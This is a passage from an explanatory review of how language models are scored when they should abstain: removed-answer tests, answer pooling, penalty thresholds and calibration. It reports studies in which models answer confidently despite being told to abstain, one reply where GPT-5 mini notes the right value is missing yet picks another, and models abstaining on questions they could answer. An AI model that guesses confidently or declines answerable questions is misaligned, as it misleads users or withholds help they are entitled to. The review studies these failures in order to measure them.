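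They also compared three instructions. One stated only the points and told the model to maximise its expected score, another added that it should abstain if unsure, and the most explicit told it to abstain if none of the choices was correct. The last three columns show how often each model chose a wrong option on questions it had solved three times out of three:

| Model | Accuracy before deletion | Points only | Abstain if unsure | Abstain if none is correct |
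|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.5% | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96.5% | 21.7% | 22.8% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 94.1% | 23.4% | 20.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.3% | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78.1% | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |

Under the most explicit instruction, GPT-5 still chose a wrong option on 10.2% of such questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4%. The wording of the instruction mattered far more than the size of the penalty. With the explicit instruction, GPT-5 mini's rate was 13.1% when the penalty for a wrong answer was half a point and 13.2% when it was two points. Telling models to abstain "if unsure" helped little, which makes sense if a model is confident in its calculation but the result isn't among the options.

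Mathematics may be a favourable case. On 340 MMLU questions from many subjects, GPT-5 mini chose a wrong option on 42.2% of those it had reliably solved. This figure is not strictly comparable with the mathematics figure, because the MMLU questions had only four options to begin with. With so few options, a model can more easily pick the right one three times by ruling out the others, even if it couldn't produce the answer without the options.

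### Answer pooling and elimination credit

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, built another removed-answer test by merging the options of several questions. Suppose a passage comes with five questions of four options each. Under their method, answer pooling, the model receives all five questions and a single shuffled list of 20 options, and matches each question to one option without using any option twice. With $N$ questions and $M$ options, a random assignment gets every question right with probability

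$$\frac{(M-N)!}{M!}$$

For five questions and 20 options, this probability is about one in 1.9 million, compared with one in 1,024 for guessing all five correctly when the questions are separate.

A model that recognises the right answer should find it in either list, but one that works by ruling out three weak alternatives will do worse on the pool, which contains the plausible answers to the other questions. Eltahir and colleagues call the drop in accuracy from the separate questions to the pool the elimination credit. On QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with long passages, it was 3 percentage points for Gemini 3.8 Flash (95.5% against 92.3%) and 24 points for Qwen2.5 7B (70.4% against 46.7%). Because the credit varies between models, pooling can change their ranking. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b beat Gemma 3 12B by 76.6% to 73.1% on the separate questions but lost by 56.2% to 58.3% on the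 pool.

When Eltahir and colleagues filled the pool with correct answers from unrelated groups instead of the questions' own wrong options, every text model scored at least as well as on ordinary multiple choice, so the longer list and the matching format were not what lowered the scores. The term "elimination credit" still implies a particular explanation. A model may be able to tell the right answer from three alternatives but not from 19, as in Lee and Son's lists of up to 100 sentences, and one could call that imprecise knowledge rather than elimination. Some pools also contained a second acceptable answer, which could explain part of the smaller credits. Screening models flagged this possibility for 7.5% of the QuALITY questions.

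To test abstention, Eltahir and colleagues deleted the correct answers to two of the five questions in each group. They then presented the same questions in three ways: as a pool with permission to write "none", as separate questions with the same permission, and as separate questions with "none of these" printed as an option. The false-answer rate is the share of questions without a correct option that the model answered anyway. The last column shows how often the model wrongly declined a question that still had its correct answer. The table covers eight of the eleven models:

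| Model | False answers, pool | False answers, permission only | False answers, printed option | Wrongly declined, printed option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69.8% | 30.0% | 24.2% | 16.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 67.7% | 49.7% | 33.7% | 13.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.7% | 57.2% | 44.0% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 99.3% | 77.7% | 52.2% | 10.9% |
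| Gemma 3 12B | 97.0% | 80.7% | 56.3% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.5% | 93.0% | 38.0% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 99.8% | 97.5% | 45.7% | 18.9% |

When models had permission to abstain but no printed option to do so, their false-answer rates on the separate questions ranged from 12.0% to 97.5%. All eleven gave fewer false answers when the option was printed. Accuracy was a poor predictor of how often a model gave false answers. In the pool, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were about equally accurate on the questions that kept their answers (75.0% and 75.3%), but their false-answer rates were 27.8% and 69.8%. The models answered with little or no reasoning, so they might do better if they could reason through the passage first.

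### Failing to notice, or following the format?

A model may choose a wrong option because it doesn't detect that the right one is missing. Or it may detect this but choose anyway because the prompt seems to require a letter. The score is the same in both cases, but a clearer prompt should help only with the second.

In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) tested whether models would reject two wrong answers to an easy sum when told to respond with a letter. A typical prompt asked for 0 + 0, offered "1" and "4", and told the model to respond solely with A or B. A model passed if it either pointed out that both options were wrong or gave the correct sum. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 0.1% of the time, although it was always right when one of the two options was correct. When warned that the answer might not be listed, it passed 99% of the time. This result doesn't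 show whether the warning worked by giving the model permission to reject both options or by prompting it to check them.

In a more informative experiment, Góral and colleagues replaced the numbers with unrelated nouns such as "chair" and "apple". GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku consistently picked one, while Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2-Math 7B never did. A model that can add is unlikely to have mistaken "chair" for a possible sum. The models were also more likely to object when the prompt didn't demand A or B. These models date from 2024. Also, a user who insists on a bare A or B has arguably asked for this behaviour.

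Training to follow instructions probably affects how often a model passes. Without a warning, the base version of Qwen2-Math 7B passed 99% of the time, and the version trained on human preferences only 16%. A base model is more likely to ignore the request for a letter and write out the sum, which counts as a pass. But training doesn't always lower the rate. DeepSeekMath 7B passed 92% of the time as a base model, 12% after instruction tuning and 100% after further training on human preferences.

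Kim and Jung include two replies in which GPT-5 mini found the right value and still chose a wrong option. In one, it calculated the sum of an infinite series as about 1.58198 and selected 1.618 as the closest choice. In the other, it stated that the correct value, 3, was not among the choices, then concluded that the intended answer "must be 6". That choice might have been a reasonable bet on a misprint, since with 4 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, answering raises the expected score if the chance of matching the answer key is above one in five. But the model had been instructed to abstain if no choice was correct. Two examples don't show how often this happens.

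Eltahir and colleagues provide broader evidence by comparing formats on identical questions with the same answers missing. When Qwen3 8B was allowed to write "none" but did not see it on the list, it answered 97.5% of the questions that had no correct option. Printing "none of these" as an option cut this to 45.7%. The model picked the printed option on 54.3% of the questions without a correct answer and only 18.9% of those with one, so it was not just choosing the option at random. It could tell the two kinds of question apart to some extent, but it made almost no use of this ability when "none" was not on the list.

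A similar gap appears on open questions. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly ten models leaned towards answering rather than saying they didn't know, before they wrote anything. This measure separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, yet the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones.

Format can't explain every error. Seven of the eight models in the table above still gave false answers to between 24% and 56% of the questions when "none of these" was listed as an option, probably in large part because they didn't notice that the correct answer was missing. Kim and Jung's results without written reasoning also suggest this. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose a wrong option on 13.6% of its reliably solved questions when it could reason first, but on 69.5% when it had to answer immediately. A model that hasn't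 worked out the answer has nothing to compare the options with. Adding such an option to a letter-scored test would therefore let the model decline, but it would still have to notice the missing answer without writing out any reasoning.

### Abstaining on questions a model can answer

An extra option can also lower accuracy on questions whose correct answer is still available. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" to two sets of true-or-false logic questions, FLD and FOLIO, and to four multiple-choice tests. They took 500 questions from each. Accuracy before and after the change was as follows for the two logic sets and two of the multiple-choice tests:

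| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4 nano | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLD (true or false) | 78.4% → 53.0% | 61.9% → 23.2% | 76.5% → 54.1% |
| FOLIO (true or false) | 87.0% → 75.4% | 84.2% → 72.0% | 88.0% → 79.2% |
| MMLU (four options) | 89.2% → 88.8% | 76.1% → 75.5% | 90.1% → 90.1% |
| MedQA (four options) | 94.2% → 92.6% | 82.8% → 79.9% | 97.1% → 94.3% |

On the true-or-false questions, accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. On MMLU they chose it on no more than 2.4% of questions. Labelling the logic options A, B and C made little difference, so the use of letters doesn't explain the contrast with MMLU. Moving "Unknown" to another position changed how often the models chose it by at most 4.1 percentage points.

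Ling and colleagues argue that the models abstained because of the extra option, not because they were uncertain. Their main evidence is that models got about 66% right when they were asked the same questions again without the "Unknown" option they had chosen. Guessing between the two remaining options would get 50%, so this evidence is weaker than it sounds. By the usual correction for guessing, a score of 66% corresponds to knowing about 32% of the answers and guessing the rest. Many of the abstentions may therefore have reflected real uncertainty, although a substantial share did not.

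The type of question may also explain why models chose "Unknown" so often. In FLD and FOLIO, the given facts can prove a conclusion, contradict it or leave it open, and "Unknown" is the standard label for a conclusion left open. Ling and colleagues used only true and false items for the main test, but a model could still treat "Unknown" as a claim that the facts don't settle the conclusion, rather than as a way to abstain. That would fit the models' explanations, which attributed the choice to the question being unanswerable in at least 94.6% of cases. There is no obvious reason to read "Unknown" this way in a medical question with four options.

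Replacing "Unknown" with a random word, such as "Cerulean" or "Triangular", changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. Ling and colleagues conclude that the presence of an extra option matters more than its meaning. But one model's explanation for choosing "Cerulean" described it as "a placeholder for uncertainty", so the odd word may have gained a meaning from its place beside "True" and "False". Small instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4 chose "Unknown" more often than their base versions did, but this gap had largely closed at 26 and 31 billion parameters.

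Excessive abstention also occurs on multiple-choice questions. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, wrote 194 questions about findings from Arctic research and always printed the option "I abstain from answering". Each of eight models answered every question three times with the correct answer on the list and three times with another wrong option in its place. With the correct answer present, the abstention rates were:

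- 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra and 0.2% for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol
- 6.0% to 6.4% for two Gemini models
- 36.1% to 48.5% for three Claude models
- 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra

Removing the correct answer raised these rates by only 5.05 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points). A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model can detect that the correct answer is missing, since most of these abstentions would have occurred even with the correct answer among the options.

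Wilcox and colleagues call it false abstention when a model declines to answer although the correct answer is listed. The term fits the scoring rule, but these abstentions may be reasonable, because many of the questions ask what a single study found in a particular place and season, and the models had to answer without the study. A model that hasn't learned the finding has good reason to abstain whether or not the correct answer is listed, and it can't detect that the answer has been removed. Unlike Kim and Jung, Wilcox and colleagues did not restrict the comparison to questions that a model had previously solved, so they can't separate excessive caution from lack of knowledge.

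The combined score gives credit for choosing the correct answer when it is among the options and for abstaining when it is not. ChatGPT Astra had the highest median, 54.1%, but a model that abstained on every question would score about 50%. Astra abstained on 63% of the questions that kept their correct answer, so its accuracy on those questions could be at most 37%.

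## Which scoring rules give models a reason to abstain?

Models cannot abstain under letter scoring. They can when they write out their answers, but accuracy gives them no reason to, because a blank and an error both score zero. A rule gives a model a reason to abstain only if it penalises errors enough relative to blanks. The traditional deduction of a third of a point per error on four-option questions is too small, because even a blind guess scores zero on average, the same as a blank. Experiments from 2026 also found that many models hardly change their behaviour when the prompt announces a larger penalty.

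### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Training a model to write "I don't know" instead of guessing lowers its accuracy on written answers but not its letter score, as in the example of models P and Q.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the general argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Suppose a grader awards 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none. Some answer always has a chance above zero, so abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. The same is true for a model with web search whenever the search fails to settle the question.

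"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines how ten influential benchmarks score "I don't know". Nine of them, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, give it no credit. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could get a 3 or 4, which is lower than the 5 or 6 that a reply with factual errors could get.

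This shows that guessing earns points, but not that models guess for that reason. According to the later *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), developers use benchmark scores to choose data, algorithms and the models they release, so they are less likely to keep a technique that prevents errors but lowers accuracy. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) describes a more direct cause. Some benchmarks are also used for training, and reinforcement learning on them rewards correct answers but never abstaining.

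A comparison in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post with the same title as the 2025 paper, shows how accuracy can favour the less cautious model. It uses SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions without answer options:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, scores two points higher on accuracy but makes almost three times as many errors. Deducting a twentieth of a point per error would reverse their ranking.

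The example also counts against a strong version of the argument, since OpenAI released the more cautious model despite its lower accuracy. The incentive to guess is real, but neither version of the paper measures how much of models' guessing comes from developers' use of benchmark scores.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and an error costs $L$ points. A model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right can expect

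$$p - (1-p)L$$

points from answering. This is above zero only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

which is the threshold for answering. Some common penalties give these thresholds:

| Points lost per error | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 0% |
| 1/9 (usual deduction with ten options) | 10% |
| 1/3 (usual deduction with four options) | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
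| 9 | 90% |

The usual correction for guessing deducts $1/(n-1)$ for each wrong answer, which puts the threshold for answering at $1/n$, the chance level. If a model's probabilities for the $n$ options sum to one, the largest is at least $1/n$. Its best answer therefore never falls below the threshold, and the model can still maximize its expected score by answering every question.

An evaluator can get the same effect by rewarding blanks instead of penalising errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns $t$ and an error earns 0, answering pays only when $p > t$. Subtracting $t$ from every score and dividing by $1-t$ turns this into the penalty rule, with $L = t/(1-t)$. A blank worth 0.75 points is thus equivalent to a penalty of 3. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.)

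### An experiment with the rule in the prompt

A model can't account for a penalty it hasn't been told about. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule next to each question. They also want developers to add these rubrics to established benchmarks, because a separate test for false statements would have little influence among the many tests that reward guessing.

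They tried this on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The experiment asked whether the scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing errors:

1. The model answers the question twice.
2. The same model compares the two answers.
3. If they agree, the first answer counts. If not, the model abstains.

Kalai and colleagues scored each model with and without this consistency check. In some runs the prompt contained only the question. In others it also stated a threshold of 0%, 50%, 75% or 90%, corresponding to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, and said how much credit an abstention would earn. At a penalty of 0 the prompt told the model never to abstain, so the check selected the better of the two answers instead. In the table, each cell gives the average score without the check and then with it:

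| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Penalty 1, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

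When the prompt didn't state the scoring rule, the check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every penalised score. When the prompt did state the rule, the check raised both. The accuracy gain is less impressive than it looks, because choosing the better of two answers is a different technique from abstaining when they disagree. A penalty of 1 favoured the check even when the prompt didn't mention the penalty, so the incentive to abstain doesn't depend on announcing it.

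The announcement adds that one model can guess on one test and leave questions unanswered on another. Claude Opus 4.5 gained nine points of accuracy when the prompt told it to guess. Its scores without a stated rule imply that it had left about a third of the questions unanswered, compared with about 1% for Gemini 3 Pro. An accuracy comparison between the two therefore partly measured their tendency to guess. In a separate run, the same instruction reversed the order of GPT-5 mini and o4-mini. GPT-5 mini scored 16.0% to o4-mini's 20.6% when it could decline to answer but wasn't told the scoring rule, and 21.8% to 20.2% when the prompt asked for a best guess.

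In all but one case, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, though not nearly enough. At the higher penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

### How closely models follow a stated threshold

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found even weaker responses to penalties. They tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and a set of school mathematics problems, with stated penalties of up to 100 points per error. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, but the models still answered almost everything. Instructing them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

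The researchers also applied the threshold themselves, counting an answer only if the model had stated enough confidence in it. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5 mini's average from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. All ten models improved, so their stated confidence contained information that they had not used when deciding whether to answer. But none reached zero, the score for always abstaining, so they were still too confident.

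A rise in abstention doesn't prove that a model follows the threshold either. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave short factual questions to 12 versions of open models with three to eight billion parameters. One prompt stated only a threshold, and another added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should have made the models abstain more.

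Without the extra line, the higher threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. For one of the 12 versions, up to 40% of questions received contradictory decisions that no fixed estimate of the chance of being right can justify, such as abstaining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one.

Moon also tested whether the problem was just that the models lacked an estimate of how likely their answers were to be correct. Moon gave each model its own answer, the probability that it was correct and the threshold, then asked whether to submit the answer, so the model only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means switching decisions exactly where the rule requires, the models averaged 0.037. So for these small models, better knowledge of their own uncertainty wouldn't have been enough to make them follow the rule.

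Larger models seem to do better, though imperfectly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B's confidence predicted when it would abstain. Without a stated threshold, it tended to answer when its confidence was above about 39%. When the prompt stated a threshold, the model gave its confidence too little weight. An extra percentage point of confidence offset a rise in the threshold of only about two-thirds of a point.

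The size of the penalty also had little effect in Kim and Jung's removed-answer tests, but with 4 points for a right answer, their penalties moved the threshold for answering only from 11% to 33%. A model that was either fairly sure of an option or sure that none was correct would have made the same choice at every penalty.

### Seven ways to score 31 models

SimpleQA has no answer options, so the results may not carry over to multiple choice. *Check The Scoreboard*, the August 2026 comparison of scoring rules from education, used 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, and its prompts stated every rule. It measured how closely the order of the 31 models under each rule matched their order by accuracy, where 1 means an identical order. The results on ARC were:

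| Rule | What the model does | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, reworded prompt | Chooses one option | 0.93 |
| Negative marking | Chooses one option or abstains; an error costs $1/(n-1)$ | 0.94 |
| Confidence-based marking | Chooses one option and states low, medium or high confidence | 0.95 |
| Point allocation | Divides a total of 1 among the options | 0.86 |
| Answer-until-correct | Tries again after each error | 0.86 |
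| Elimination | Lists the options it thinks are wrong | 0.80 |
| Elimination with negative marking | The same, with a deduction for eliminating the right option | 0.80 |

Negative marking changed the models' ranking no more than rewording the accuracy prompt did. This doesn't show that penalties are pointless, because the deduction was the traditional one, which makes abstaining worthwhile only when a model's confidence in its answer is below the chance level. No model could expect to gain by abstaining, and most rarely abstained on ARC and MMLU.

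If a model answers every question, its score under negative marking equals its accuracy corrected for guessing, so models that answer everything rank in the same order under both measures. The published MMLU scores fit this closely. GPT-5's accuracy of 93.8% becomes 0.917 after the correction, and it scored 0.920 under negative marking. GPT-4.1's corrected accuracy is 0.816, and it scored 0.812. Cohere's Command R+, which abstained more than any other model, scored 0.618, about five points below its corrected accuracy of 0.668. A lower score would be expected from a model that abstains when the rule gives it no reason to.

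The comparison therefore provides little evidence about a penalty of 1 or 3. The case for penalties also doesn't depend on whether they change the ranking of models. A developer choosing between two versions of a model would have a reason to prefer the one with fewer errors, even if neither version changed places with a competitor.

Elimination changes the ranking more because it rewards partial knowledge. Under the version with deductions, each wrong option that a model eliminates earns $1/(n-1)$ and eliminating the right one costs a full point. If an option has a probability $q$ of being right, eliminating it pays when

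$$\frac{1-q}{n-1} - q > 0$$

which means $q < 1/n$. Suppose a model has ruled out two of four options and can't decide between the other two. It can eliminate the two bad options and stop, for a certain 2/3 of a point. Eliminating one more would lower its expected score to 1/3. Choosing one of the two under ordinary negative marking is also worth 1/3 on average. Elimination thus gives a model a reason to leave a question partly open, which the traditional penalty does not.

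Confidence-based marking rewards a model for admitting doubt without requiring it to leave the question blank. A right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 points at low, medium or high confidence, and a wrong answer loses 0, 2 or 6. To maximize its expected score, a model should state low confidence when its chance of being right is below 67%, medium between 67% and 80%, and high above 80%. The models tested mostly stated high confidence on ARC and MMLU and were less confident on the harder SuperGPQA.

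The rankings probably change partly because the rules require different kinds of output. Llama 3.1 70B answered 75.4% of MMLU questions correctly but scored only 0.002 under point allocation, which looks more like a result of unusable output than of poor judgement. Of the rules tested, answer-until-correct often best matched the order of models on LLM Arena, a site where users vote for the replies they prefer. But it rewards recovery from an error after feedback and doesn't measure whether a model should have answered in the first place. It also requires much longer inputs, with a median of about 45,700 tokens on SuperGPQA, compared with 1,600 for ordinary accuracy.

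### Adding a threshold to letter scoring

Evaluators can keep letter scoring and still allow blanks by counting the most probable letter only if its probability reaches a threshold $\tau$. They then report coverage (the share of questions with a counted answer) and accuracy on those questions. In the earlier worked example, B had a restricted probability of 0.40, so a threshold of 0.5 would turn the answer into a blank.

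A single threshold gives only one point on a curve. These invented results for 100 questions show how accuracy can rise as coverage falls, and what each threshold would score under different penalties:

| Threshold | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Accuracy on counted answers | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 70 | 30 | 70% | **70** | 40 | −20 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 64 | 16 | 80% | 64 | **48** | 16 |
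| 0.9 | 40% | 38 | 2 | 95% | 38 | 36 | **32** |

Each row is the best choice under one of the penalties. If the model were perfectly calibrated, the evaluator could set the threshold directly at $L/(1+L)$. The base model in Kadavath and colleagues' experiments was well calibrated on ordinary MMLU questions, but chat models generally aren't.

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, measured the calibration of 14 chat models on five multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag. Each model wrote a letter, and they recorded the probability it had given that letter within its whole vocabulary. This probability would also be low if the model had been likely to write something other than a letter. The probabilities were consistently too high, and more accurate models were not better calibrated.

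But the probabilities a model gives its answers can be inaccurate and still separate right answers from wrong ones. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a model always puts 0.9 on its right answers and 0.8 on its wrong ones. It is overconfident, yet abstaining below a threshold between the two values would remove every error. They measured this separation by AUC, where guessing scores 50%. The AUC was 85.5% for GPT-4 Turbo, 81.7% for Llama 3 70B and 51.8% for Falcon 7B, the least accurate model. Across the 14 models, AUC correlated strongly with accuracy (a correlation of 0.83).

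For each model, they then used 20 questions with known answers to choose a threshold and applied it to the rest. The scores below are points per 100 questions:

| Model | Penalty 1, all answers | Penalty 1, with threshold | Penalty 2, all answers | Penalty 2, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.3 | 73.6 | 60.0 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 56.8 | 56.8 | 35.2 | 46.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.5 | 38.8 | 1.7 | 27.0 |
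| Llama 3 8B | 17.1 | 23.5 | −24.3 | 10.3 |
| Falcon 7B | −41.9 | −1.1 | −112.9 | −2.7 |

The gain for Falcon 7B means little, since any model with a negative score can reach zero by leaving every question blank. The gains for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B at a penalty of 2 are better evidence, because both models ended well above zero. At a penalty of 1, the strongest models gained almost nothing, because they were right so often that the threshold discarded correct answers along with wrong ones.

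These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the method needs some questions with known answers that resemble the test questions. Moon asked models whether their own answers were true, calibrated the resulting probabilities and applied a threshold to them. This clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 50% when the calibration used answers from the same collections as the test questions. It did worse than the instruction at a threshold of 75% when the calibration used trivia questions and the test questions came from another collection, PopQA.

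With a threshold, the scoring program rather than the model leaves the question blank, so the model may still give a user a confident wrong answer. Reporting accuracy against coverage would encourage developers to preserve the information in the letter probabilities, but not to train a model to write "I don't know".

### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a widely followed benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, already penalises errors in written answers. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer doesn't change it. A wrong answer therefore has a penalty of 1, and the threshold above which a model should answer is a 50% chance of being right.

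When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), Anthropic's models led because they made fewer errors, while OpenAI's and xAI's ranked high mainly because they were more accurate. In a later snapshot of the original version (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*), GPT-6 Astra leads with 44. In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores, so results from the two versions are not comparable.

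On the new version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and left about 9% without a full answer. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time, so its lead comes much more from knowledge than from declining to answer.

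Artificial Analysis reports this last share separately as the "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers divided by all questions that a model did not answer correctly. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, is next at 8%. A model could get a rate of 0% by declining every question, so the rate makes sense only alongside accuracy.

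### The choice of penalty

The AA-Omniscience results also show why the size of the penalty is disputed. With a penalty of 3 instead of 1, Claude Fable 5.2's score would fall from 67 to about 43. Gemini 4 Carbon makes so few errors that it would then overtake Claude if it answered more than about half of the questions correctly. The two rankings reflect different assumptions about how much harm an error does, and neither is the true one.

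Kalai and colleagues accept that the harm from a wrong answer depends on the situation. An invented meaning for an acronym matters less than an invented weight limit for a lift. If the prompt states the penalty, evaluators don't have to agree on one correct value, because they can test several and see whether the model adapts. But users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so a model that behaves well when given a threshold may not do so in ordinary conversations. A score for right, wrong and blank answers also has no category for a reply such as "I would guess Mercury", which may be the most useful one.

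Ravikumar proposes recording right answers, errors and abstentions as three separate outcomes and publishing the abstention rate. Readers could then apply whatever penalty suits their use. This works for comparing finished results, but a model might have abstained more or less often if the test had stated the reader's penalty.

### Models that misjudge their own confidence

Even a well-chosen penalty depends on how accurately a model estimates its chance of being right. If a model assigns 90% probability to answers that are right 60% of the time, it will keep answering despite a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, and lose 0.6 points per question on average (0.6 − 0.4 × 3). An underconfident model will leave some questions blank even though answering them would have raised its expected score.

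Even if the penalty should lower the score of a model that doesn't know its limits, the score alone can't show whether that is why it is low. In Moon's experiment, all 12 model versions scored below zero at a threshold of 75%, although the versions of OLMo 3 abstained on 48% to 70% of the questions and those of Tulu 3 on only 5% to 6%. When the 12 versions had to answer every question, they were right on just 35% to 61%. The penalised score combined the effects of lack of knowledge and poor decisions about when to answer.

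Reporting calibration alongside accuracy helps only partly. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question falsely, attach 0% confidence to each answer and have no calibration error. A user who ignored the confidence figures would receive only false answers.
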